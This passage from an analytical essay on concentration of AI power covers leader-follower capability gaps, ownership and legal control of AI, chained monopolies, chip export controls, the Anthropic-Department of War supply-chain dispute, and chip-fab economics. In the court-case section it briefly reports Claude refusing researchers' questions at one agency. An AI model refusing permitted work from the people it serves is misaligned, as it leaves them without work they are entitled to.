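Buterin's argument, however, holds only if local authorities run their own physical security, the leader can't disable everyone's defences at once, and the leader doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He therefore wants capabilities to spread enough to maintain a balance of power. He supports initiatives such as Public AI that aim to distribute capabilities widely, and thinks hostility to open source becomes riskier. But he doesn't think openness alone justifies speeding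 up frontier AI, and he calls his own arguments speculative.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments and agreed with much of it, including the point about open source. His main doubt is whether an independent second-best AI would exist by then. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors, work with them or drive them out of business. He also thinks good defences would not be enough, because France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots built by much larger economies.

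Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders to overcome, but Tom Davidson replied in the comments that six months seems fine because rolling out physical infrastructure would take years. Another commenter, abramdemski, said that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If so, a country could have many suppliers whose systems all share the same dangerous fault.

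Buterin is most convincing about disease, where a filter or a vaccine can work without being as sophisticated as the pathogen's designer. He is less convincing about armies, which have to beat each other. Both arguments depend on a capable AI existing outside the leader's control, and he makes a stronger case that such an AI would be valuable than that it would survive.

### Today's capability and the leader's

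"AI will spread" can mean that everyone will soon have the capabilities the leader has today, or that everyone will catch up with the leader. Falling prices and cheap copying support the first claim. They don't by themselves slow the leader down, so a household could have a model as good as today's best and still be further behind the leader than it is now.

A short lag between leader and follower is good evidence that people will soon have today's capability, but how close they will be to the leader also depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability τ years after the leader, and the leader's capability, measured by the useful work it can do, doubles every d years. The leader can then always do 2^(τ/d) times as much as the follower. With a six-month lag, that is about 1.4 times as much if capability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every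 three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

Buterin made much the same argument to 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap. For example, someone who discovers how to multiply compute by a hundred can use that compute to make the next discoveries before anyone else.

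Followers can also match the quality of the leader's AI but still have much less of it. If a town has enough chips to run a hundred copies of a downloadable model and a firm has enough to run a million, the firm can do ten thousand times as much work with it.

For many purposes this wouldn't matter. An AI that can manage a greenhouse doesn't get worse at it when someone else buys a better one, and a town that mainly wants food and medical care may be content with last year's model. But it would matter in a contest. The town might run its own farms and clinics for years and still lose a lawsuit over its water supply to a firm with ten thousand times as many AI lawyers.

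## The case that ownership and law decide who controls AI

Some writers on AI focus less on how scarce an input is than on what its owner may do with it, because an owner doesn't have full control if a judge can rule against it. Suppose one company owns the only bridge into a valley. If it may turn people away, charge what it likes and ignore complaints, it can more or less run the valley. If the law requires it to let everyone cross at a published toll, it earns a steady income but decides very little, even though the bridge is just as scarce.

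On this view, the holder of a scarce input controls the people who need it only if the holder may refuse to serve them, may set the terms, and cannot be overruled. Governments have taken these powers away from railways and water companies by making them serve everyone who asks, regulating their prices or nationalising them. They could do the same to a company that hosts AI.

### Hosting without control

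The bank in Barnett's comparison is a host in this position, since it holds its customers' accounts but does not control them. Barnett also mentions the servers that Amazon rents out. Amazon has final control over each server, but it needs its customers' payments and could not use so many servers itself, so it lets customers run more or less what they like.

Banks rarely cut customers off in a conflict, which the commenter on Barnett's post thought an AI host could do. Banks hold back partly because courts, regulators and police protect customers, and none of these institutions needs that particular bank to function. A company whose AI ran the courts' paperwork, the tax office and the police would be in a much stronger position than a bank. The need for customers may also restrain an AI host less than it restrains Amazon today, because if AI can do almost any work, the owner of a million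 chips could use them all for itself.

Barnett accepts that we might misjudge who controls AI. A host might seize AI that its customers thought was theirs and get away with it, or a government might turn out to have been in control because it could nationalise the AI. He treats these as errors of perception that leave his distinctions intact. That's fair as a point about definitions, but it doesn't help a town that has to sign a contract before it knows how the host would behave in a serious dispute. The town would be safer with a copy of the weights and an agreement with a second host.

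### When decisions move to the centre

Owners can also sell their rights to each other, so a law that spreads ownership widely today does not determine who will own things later. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model who would end up with ownership if the parties chose the most productive arrangement. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners must fail because much useful knowledge is local, short-lived and hard to put into words. AI might weaken this argument by turning that knowledge into data that others can use, and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it.

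Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. They first agree whether headquarters or the managers will own the cafés. Each party then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds. Owners can keep their cafés if bargaining fails, so they get a larger share and have more reason to make the effort.

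The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, which pays each of the three parties the average of what it adds when they join the business in random order. There are six orders. In two of them, a given manager arrives last and completes the team, which then has both cafés no matter who owns them. In one, the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because the model does not let the managers team up without headquarters.

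Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has one café. If headquarters can direct both cafés together, the value rises to λv, where λ is at least 1. A manager who works alone but owns a café gets only αv, where α is between 0 and 1. Leaving out the two orders in which ownership makes no difference, the manager's reward for extra effort is:

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
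- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total if this condition holds. If a manager alone could achieve a fifth of what she achieves with headquarters, the condition would require coordination to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

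Suppose that only the second manager knows how to run the second café. Until he joins, the café is useless to headquarters and the first manager, so owning it brings them no gain from coordination. The first manager's reward under central ownership falls from λv/6 to v/6, which is less than she would get as an owner. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would have expected. But if AI can record what the second manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café. This removes an obstacle to centralisation, which is then worthwhile only if coordination matters enough to meet the condition above.

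The other channel is processing capacity. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them. Coordination then raises the value of effort in K cafés, while central ownership weakens the incentives of all N managers. Across all possible orders of arrival, a manager comes after headquarters but not last with probability (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), and before headquarters with probability one half. Adding up the managers' rewards under each arrangement gives a new condition:

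λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow 25 cafés needs λ above about 4.8. If AI lets it follow all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to early examples from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite a fall in single-location shops' share of American retail sales and employment, from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. These trends fit the model, but they came well before today's AI, and chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk.

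Decisions may stay local for several reasons. Some knowledge, especially about rare cases, may never be recorded as data. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to act by itself. The law may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may prefer a human judge. If headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, local owners can use it too. A downloadable model might give a town this knowledge, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect decisions to be centralised where coordination matters a lot.

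The model has a large gap as a guide to power. In it, the parties choose the owners together to maximize their total gain. A town might do well financially by handing its waterworks to a distant operator on these terms, but the model doesn't account for the operator later using the waterworks to make the town obey.

### Several bottlenecks in a row

Chips, data centres, models and robots might each end up with a different monopolist. In a simple economic model, customers can end up worse off with four monopolists than with one.

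Suppose that demand for an AI service is Q = 1 − P and that production costs are zero. P is the price as a fraction of the lowest price at which nobody would buy, and Q is the quantity sold as a fraction of what people would take for free. A monopolist earns P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 1/2. It then sells 1/2 and earns 1/4.

Suppose instead that four necessary inputs have four separate owners, and each sets a price p without consulting the others. An owner who raises its price slightly gains in proportion to the amount sold, Q, but loses in proportion to p because the higher total price drives some customers away. Each owner therefore stops raising its price when p equals Q. With four owners, p = Q = 1 − 4p, so each charges 1/5. The customer pays 4/5 in total and buys only 1/5. With n owners, the total price is n/(n + 1).

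| Separate owners | Total price | Amount sold | Owners' total profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

Buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. Each owner ignores the harm its high price does to the others, so everybody loses. If all four merged and shared the profit equally, each would earn 0.0625 instead of 0.04, and buyers would pay less.

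But the merger might be hard to arrange. If only two of the four merge, three sellers remain and each earns 0.0625, so the merged pair gets less than the 0.08 its members earned separately, while the two that stayed out each earn more than before. Even if three merge, they earn 0.11 together instead of 0.12. Each owner would therefore like the others to merge without it. Long-term contracts or shares in one another's companies could achieve some of the gain from a full merger.

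Some companies in AI already own parts of one another. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes how cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then buy cloud services from their investors. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Sharma worries that these deals bind developers to firms they might otherwise displace, and wants regulators to unwind the deals.

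If four separate owners each control one input, any of them can stop the service by withholding its input, but none can run the service without the other three. A merged owner can both run the service and stop it. Customers may therefore have to choose between a cheaper service and a supplier with less power over them.

The model leaves out coercion. The owners in it want only money and never refuse a paying customer, whereas a government might cut off another country at a loss to itself to change that country's policy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that raising the price of an input near the start of the supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product if the input is a small share of that cost. For example, if a mineral makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, tripling its price raises the cost by 2%, while cutting off the supply may stop production. The model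 also leaves out new entrants, substitutes and governments that can order an owner to sell.

### Export controls on chips

Akimitsu compares the layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A single seller scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. Production of gallium, a metal used in electronics, scores nearly 9,800, with almost all of it in one country.

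Competition law can do little about the most concentrated layers, because the sellers are abroad or in state hands. Governments instead use export controls, which forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. In 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. If the American government refuses a licence, a chip company cannot legally sell to a willing Chinese customer, so owning the scarce input does not give the company final control over who gets it.

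This supports the view that law matters more than ownership, but it does little to reassure countries that import chips. A regulated water company and its customers are subject to the same government, whereas a country that loses its supply of chips has no vote in the country that cut it off and little chance of winning in its courts. To the country that lost its supply, legal control by a foreign state looks much like the concentrated control that the first group of writers fears.

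Export controls may also weaken with use, because every refusal gives the customer a reason to build its own supply. Akimitsu finds that mineral supply is concentrated mostly in refining, which other countries could build up. Gallium, for instance, is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. Replacing a refinery may be much easier than replacing the most advanced chip-making tools, so the power to cut off supply should last longest where the equipment is hardest to copy.

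### Anthropic and the Department of War

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked in January 2026 for unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to allow domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not accept the restrictions.

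In late February and early March, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

The courts disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record "slim" and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held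 that the government did not have to show malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the statute required proof of malice.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority concluded Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. If the court is right, a customer who runs a model on its own machines still doesn't fully control it, because the developer's choices remain in the weights.

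The government's supporters argue that an army can't depend on a supplier's permission. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying an essential system while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

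In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the ruling might extend. It asks whether, if the mere ability to manipulate a service makes its supplier a risk, the same applies to a cloud company that says it will cut off a government that doesn't pay its bills. On that reading, a supplier could lose its government contracts over even an ordinary right to refuse service.

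Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by early December. The California court's injunction still blocked the broader measures, but the department could keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts.

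Neither side had complete control. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms, but it couldn't stop the government from punishing the refusal. The government used its power as a customer and then tried to make other customers leave too, but it didn't make Anthropic supply an unrestricted model. This kind of pressure works best against a company with competitors. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government might have had to choose between accepting its terms and taking it over.

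### Access by permission

A developer can also withhold a model from the public or offer it only to customers it chooses, whatever its reasons, unless a law or contract requires it to serve others. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he worries that restricting access in the name of safety lets a handful of companies decide who may work on frontier AI and what they may work on.

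His example is a policy that let Anthropic silently make some of its product's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers' criticism was enough to make the company reverse the policy, but they could object only because they had found out about it. A customer who gets a slightly worse answer cannot easily tell whether the host made it worse or the question was hard.

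Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists would pay for enough computing power, models and staff to let independent researchers work at the frontier. He compares this with the early internet, whose designers kept its protocols open so that anyone could build on them without permission.

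The comparison is weakest on cost. An open protocol is a set of rules that anyone can copy, while Konwinski says that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest private developers, though he hopes this would push its researchers towards ideas the others miss. A commons could still help check safety claims and train researchers. But if it rented its chips from the companies it was supposed to counterbalance, they could set terms for it too.

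### What a bust might do

Ownership can also change quickly in a financial crisis. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that a bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

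The largest technology companies can already absorb rivals without formally buying them. Mint's *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) describes a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired some of its executives. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have made similar deals with AI start-ups. These deals can help the buyer avoid antitrust review. A loss of confidence in AI would make AI start-ups cheaper.

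A crash might also help reformers. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator says lawmakers should prepare now to use a crash to reform the industry. The dominant firms might not be able to buy everyone else, either. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) notes that cloud companies have put billions into AI developers and data centres, and would suffer too if confidence collapsed.

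Open-weight models can outlast their developers, which is another reason to doubt that a bust would leave customers without an alternative. In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion, these models accounted for more than a third of businesses' AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, up from 23% a year earlier. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that the research behind open-weight models could support innovation after a bust, much as other assets have outlived the companies that paid for them. But many customers would still need somewhere to run the models, and a bankrupt developer's creditors would sell its data centres to whoever still had the money.

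## What a chip factory costs and whether chips can be made on a small scale

The way AI chips are made and the cost of a chip factory determine whether a small country, or even a workshop, could make its own.

### From design to finished chip

Designing a chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The engineers use specialised software to lay out the circuit, simulate it and check that a particular fab can make it. Many designers, including Nvidia, own no fab and hire a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

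The foundry prints the circuit by lithography. It coats a silicon wafer, a disc usually 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive film. A machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto the film, and a chemical then washes away part of the film, leaving a stencil. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the best of them, immersion scanners, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

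Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), they make this light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. They focus it with mirrors that take months to produce. A fab without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, but each extra exposure is another chance to misalign the pattern and ruin chips.

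After each exposure, other machines etch material away through the stencil, deposit new layers, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. Then the wafer goes back to the scanner for the next layer. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months. If each of a thousand steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37% would survive, compared with about 90% if each step ruined one in ten thousand. The share that survives is called the yield, and much of a chipmaker's skill lies in raising it.

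The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and can supply data as fast as the processor uses it. The last major step, advanced packaging, joins the memory and the processor into one unit.

Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge, as the shares below show. Most of them describe 2024 or 2025.

| Step | Who can do it | Largest share |
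|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and several cloud companies, among others | Nvidia, over 80% of GPUs for AI (OECD) |
| Design software | Mainly three firms | 74% for the three together (Akimitsu) |
| EUV scanners | ASML, a Dutch firm | 100% (Akimitsu) |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, 90% of contracts (OECD) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, about 57% (Akimitsu) |
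| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, about 90% (Akimitsu) |

Nvidia's position is the most famous in the table, but others are probably harder to challenge. It depends partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, and rivals can design chips and write software without building a factory. They still need a manufacturer, which is nearly always TSMC. In 2024 TSMC's leadership claimed that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology, although Huawei's growing output has probably made that figure too high. TSMC needs ASML's scanners, and ASML needs optics from the German firm Zeiss. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them.

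### What a fab costs

*Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that a leading-edge "2-nanometre" fab that can process about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. The "2-nanometre" label no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the chip. Most of the cost is machinery. Even a fab of the previous generation needs 80 to 100 scanners, hundreds of etching tools, hundreds of deposition tools and more than 100 inspection tools.

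Reuters puts the price of an EUV scanner at around $250 million. The newest type, called high-NA, prints finer lines and costs more than $400 million, according to a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). Buyers who can afford a scanner may still not get one, because supply is limited. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners and 131 immersion scanners worldwide, about the number needed to equip two large fabs.

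Construction is slow even for the most experienced builder. TSMC began work on its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the price of a fab doubles every four years. A new fab cost a little over $1 billion in the mid-1990s, so at that rate one would now cost roughly $200 billion. The actual price is about $30 billion, which means it has doubled about every six years. ICLE gives only $10 billion to $20 billion for an advanced fab, perhaps because it had smaller or older ones in mind. Even this slower rise has driven most companies out of making leading-edge processors, cutting their number from more than twenty around 2000 to three now.

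### A fab at a hundredth of the size

Suppose a fab costs $25 billion, makes 20,000 wafers a month, and has to pay for itself in five years. It makes 1.2 million wafers in that time, so each wafer has to cover about $21,000 of the capital cost. If the fab cost $35 billion, each would have to cover about $29,000.

Now shrink the fab to 200 wafers a month. By the six-tenths rule, it would cost

$25 billion × (1/100)^0.6 ≈ $1.6 billion

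Over five years it would make 12,000 wafers, at about $131,000 of capital each, or a little over six times as much.

The rule doesn't fit a fab very well, because a large fab is mostly machines, and halving its size hardly changes the capital cost per wafer. But once a fab has only one machine of each kind, shrinking its output further raises that cost, because it can't buy a fraction of a machine. Spread over 12,000 wafers, a single $250 million EUV scanner costs about $21,000 per wafer, as much as all the machinery and buildings of the large fab. The scanner would also be idle most of the time, because with twenty EUV layers per wafer, the small fab would need 4,000 exposures a month, which a modern scanner can do in about a day.

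A government that badly wants its own supply could probably still bear the extra cost. A wafer has room for about sixty Nvidia-sized dies (the rectangles of silicon that become chips). If half of them work, the capital cost per good die is about $700 in the large fab and about $5,000 in the small one, even if the whole scanner is counted on top of the $131,000. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator contains two such dies, so the small fab would add less than $9,000 to the cost of each accelerator. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the accelerator's price at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024. The company's gross margin is over 70%, so manufacturing costs could rise and still be below the price that buyers already pay.

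At that yield, the small fab would make enough dies for 36,000 accelerators a year. In a country of five million, that is one for every 140 people. A town could use only a small part of that output, so even a fab a hundredth of the normal size is a national project.

A much larger obstacle is the cost of developing the manufacturing process, which doesn't fall when the fab is smaller. TSMC spends more than $6 billion a year on research and development, or roughly $400 for each of the about 15 million wafers it shipped in 2025. The same spending at the small fab would be $2.5 million a wafer. A small producer would have to license another company's process, as Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker with government backing, did with IBM.

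The country would also have to buy its memory from one of three firms, and either send its wafers abroad for packaging or build a packaging plant. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a packaging plant at $2 billion to $3.5 billion per phase, which is more than our small fab would cost. Even with its own fab, the country might still depend on foreign suppliers at several points.

### Chips from garages and universities

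Some people have made chips on a far smaller scale. Sam Zeloof built a fab in his parents' garage in New Jersey and made his first chip there in 2018, while he was at school. His second, in 2021, had 100 transistors, the switches that do a chip's calculations. Its features were about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the same size as those in Intel's first processor, from 1971. Each die in a Blackwell accelerator has about 104 billion transistors, about a billion times as many as Zeloof's second chip.

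Zeloof later co-founded Atomic Semi with the chip designer Jim Keller to build small fabs with tools of their own design. They pitched the fabs as a way to make a chip within hours of designing it, which would be very useful for prototypes. Nothing the company has shown in public comes close to an AI chip. Students at Carnegie Mellon University started Hacker Fab, which publishes plans for chip-making tools that other universities can copy. Its transistors are also measured in micrometres.

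Japan's Minimal Fab is the most serious attempt to make small-scale chip production commercially useful. The national research institute AIST designed it around machines about 30 centimetres wide, which process wafers half an inch across. The wafers move between machines in sealed containers, so the building doesn't need an expensive clean room. The production line was meant to cost about a thousandth as much as a conventional fab and make small batches of specialised chips.

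Its finest features are about half a micrometre wide, roughly forty times the width of the lines an EUV scanner can print (about 13 nanometres). The wafer, at about 120 square millimetres, is also too small to hold even one of Nvidia's largest dies, which cover more than 800.

Chips as crude as the Minimal Fab's can read a sensor or control a pump, but even in great numbers they can't run a large model at any sensible cost. A Pentium processor that Intel made in 1994, with slightly larger features than the Minimal Fab's, had about 3.3 million transistors in roughly 150 square millimetres. At that density, matching the number of transistors in one Blackwell die would take nearly 40,000 Minimal Fab wafers. The result would also be slower and use far more electricity for each calculation.

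Fine lines can be made without an EUV scanner. Researchers have for years drawn features of about ten nanometres with a beam of electrons, which doesn't require a factory. But the beam draws only one spot at a time. At a typical exposure, a beam of 10 billionths of an ampere would take about 40 days to draw one dense layer on a full-size wafer, and a processor has dozens of layers. Machines with many beams are faster, and Canon sells a machine that stamps the pattern on instead. A cheap machine with high resolution and tolerable speed would help small fabs more than any saving on buildings or staff. TSMC, Samsung and Intel still rely on EUV for their leading chips.

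### China's attempt to replace the chain

China makes far more advanced chips than any garage or university. Its leading foundry, SMIC, makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR without EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* classes the process as 7-nanometre. TSMC reached volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so SMIC is about seven years behind by this measure.

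Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of the chips in 2026. It has advertised about a quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second for each one, compared with about 4.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell accelerator. On that crude comparison, the year's planned production would equal about 170,000 B200s. SMIC also gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC on comparable processes. It is trying to make up for this with volume, and aims to make 100,000 wafers a month of its 7- and 5-nanometre generations within about two years and half a million a month by 2030.

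Chinese buyers who couldn't count on getting the best chips settled for weaker ones within about a year. The OECD cites a 2025 estimate that Nvidia had 54% of the Chinese market for AI accelerators and Huawei had 28%. By May 2026, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero.

Memory may hold Chinese companies back more than processors do. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it.

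China is also building scanners. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has started mass production of immersion DUV machines, with about five due in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML made 131 in 2025. *Конкурент ASML* ("ASML's competitor"), a Ukrainian report from bin.ua, adds that some critical parts still come from Japan, that the machines are slower than ASML's, and that customers may need many months to qualify them for production. Immersion machines can print the 28-nanometre generation in a single exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several exposures.

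Existing Chinese fabs remain vulnerable in the meantime because they can depend on the maker's engineers to keep their machines running, even after paying for them. According to bin.ua, a bill before the US Congress would stop ASML from servicing immersion scanners that five Chinese companies already own.

The EUV project is harder to judge, because Reuters relied on anonymous sources. They said that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, but it had to find out whether the idea would work. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the Chinese project was technically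 feasible and only the timing was in doubt.

If China succeeds, importing countries will have a second powerful supplier of advanced chips, and the American government will find it harder to cut them off. That would matter a great deal to a country of five million. But the effort involves thousands of engineers, with Huawei coordinating companies and research institutes across China, so it is not a model for a small producer.

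### An AI company's own fab

Some large users of AI chips would rather make their own than wait for TSMC. The most ambitious plan is Elon Musk's Terafab, a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX. HotHardware's *Elon Musk Says Terafab Mega AI Chip Factory Will Be The Largest* (March 2026) describes a factory that would put every stage of production under one roof and make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power.

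Tom's Hardware calculated that meeting the target would take about 25 million logic wafers (which become processors) a year, 126 logic fabs at a realistic yield, and well over $4 trillion. At its 2025 rate of production, ASML would need 70 years to deliver the scanners for those fabs.

By November the plan was to make 1 million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. That much logic is about a seventh of what the terawatt requires, but it would still take fifteen fabs making 20,000 wafers a month each, at a total cost of around $450 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the initial investment at $16.8 billion, a little over half the price of one such fab.

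Newcomers also have a poor record. Tom's Hardware notes that every foundry founded in recent decades was a spin-off from an established chipmaker, had government backing or kept to a niche. HotHardware objected that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has the expertise to mass-produce chips. Intel has since joined the project, which partly answers both points, though Intel has struggled to keep pace with TSMC.

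Terafab would make chips only for Musk's own companies. If it works, those companies will depend less on TSMC, but nobody else will have a new supplier. Owning fabs also makes an AI developer more vertically integrated, which Korinek and Vipra list among the forces that could make the market more concentrated.

### Could AI do the engineering?

AI could probably cut the cost of chip design first, because most of that work happens on computers. If a design cost $5 million instead of several hundred million, many more organisations could afford a chip suited to their own needs. They would all need a manufacturer, so cheaper design might give TSMC more power by leaving more customers competing for the same wafers.

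AI could help a small producer most by making process development cheaper. In the example above, development cost $2.5 million per wafer. If AI cut that by a factor of 100, it would be $25,000, close to the capital cost per wafer in a large fab. But much of the development budget pays for machines and test wafers, which even cleverer engineers would still need.

They would also need time. If a wafer takes three months to go through the fab, a team that waits for each result before planning the next trial gets only four rounds a year, however fast it thinks. The team can go somewhat faster by testing many variations at once and checking some steps separately. Terafab's planners expect that having every stage on one site will cut the development cycle for a new chip from 6–9 months to a few weeks, according to the Russian-language article *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых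 пластин в месяц* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that this works for the most advanced chips.

Chipmaking also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Intel used to build new fabs under a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which required engineers to reproduce everything in the original fab that might affect the process, because they couldn't be sure which details mattered. An AI could not learn those details even by reading every published paper on chipmaking.

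The Shenzhen project suggests how much such knowledge matters. The team had state money, parts from older ASML machines and the example of a technology that already worked. Reuters' sources still thought copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. Even with them, the team has struggled to obtain optics as good as Zeiss's.

AI might eventually learn some of this craft. About 100 recent graduates on the Chinese project take scanner parts apart and put them back together while a camera at each desk records the work. AI could learn from recordings like these and from machine readings, much as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to absorb managers' local knowledge. But TSMC has records from many millions of wafers and can test an AI's suggestions on its production lines the same day. A newcomer lacks both the records and the production lines, so AI may help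 TSMC sooner than it helps anyone trying to replace TSMC.

That would keep a small producer behind the leader, but its chips could still be useful. A country that could make today's best AI chip in 2035 would be well behind TSMC, but it could run its hospitals and waterworks on chips that no foreign government could withhold. It would still need someone willing to sell it a lithography scanner to make them.

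## How fast followers catch up with the leading models

Most countries will keep buying their AI chips for now. What they can do with the chips depends on which models they can train or download, and on how far those models are behind the leading ones.

### The access effect and the performance effect

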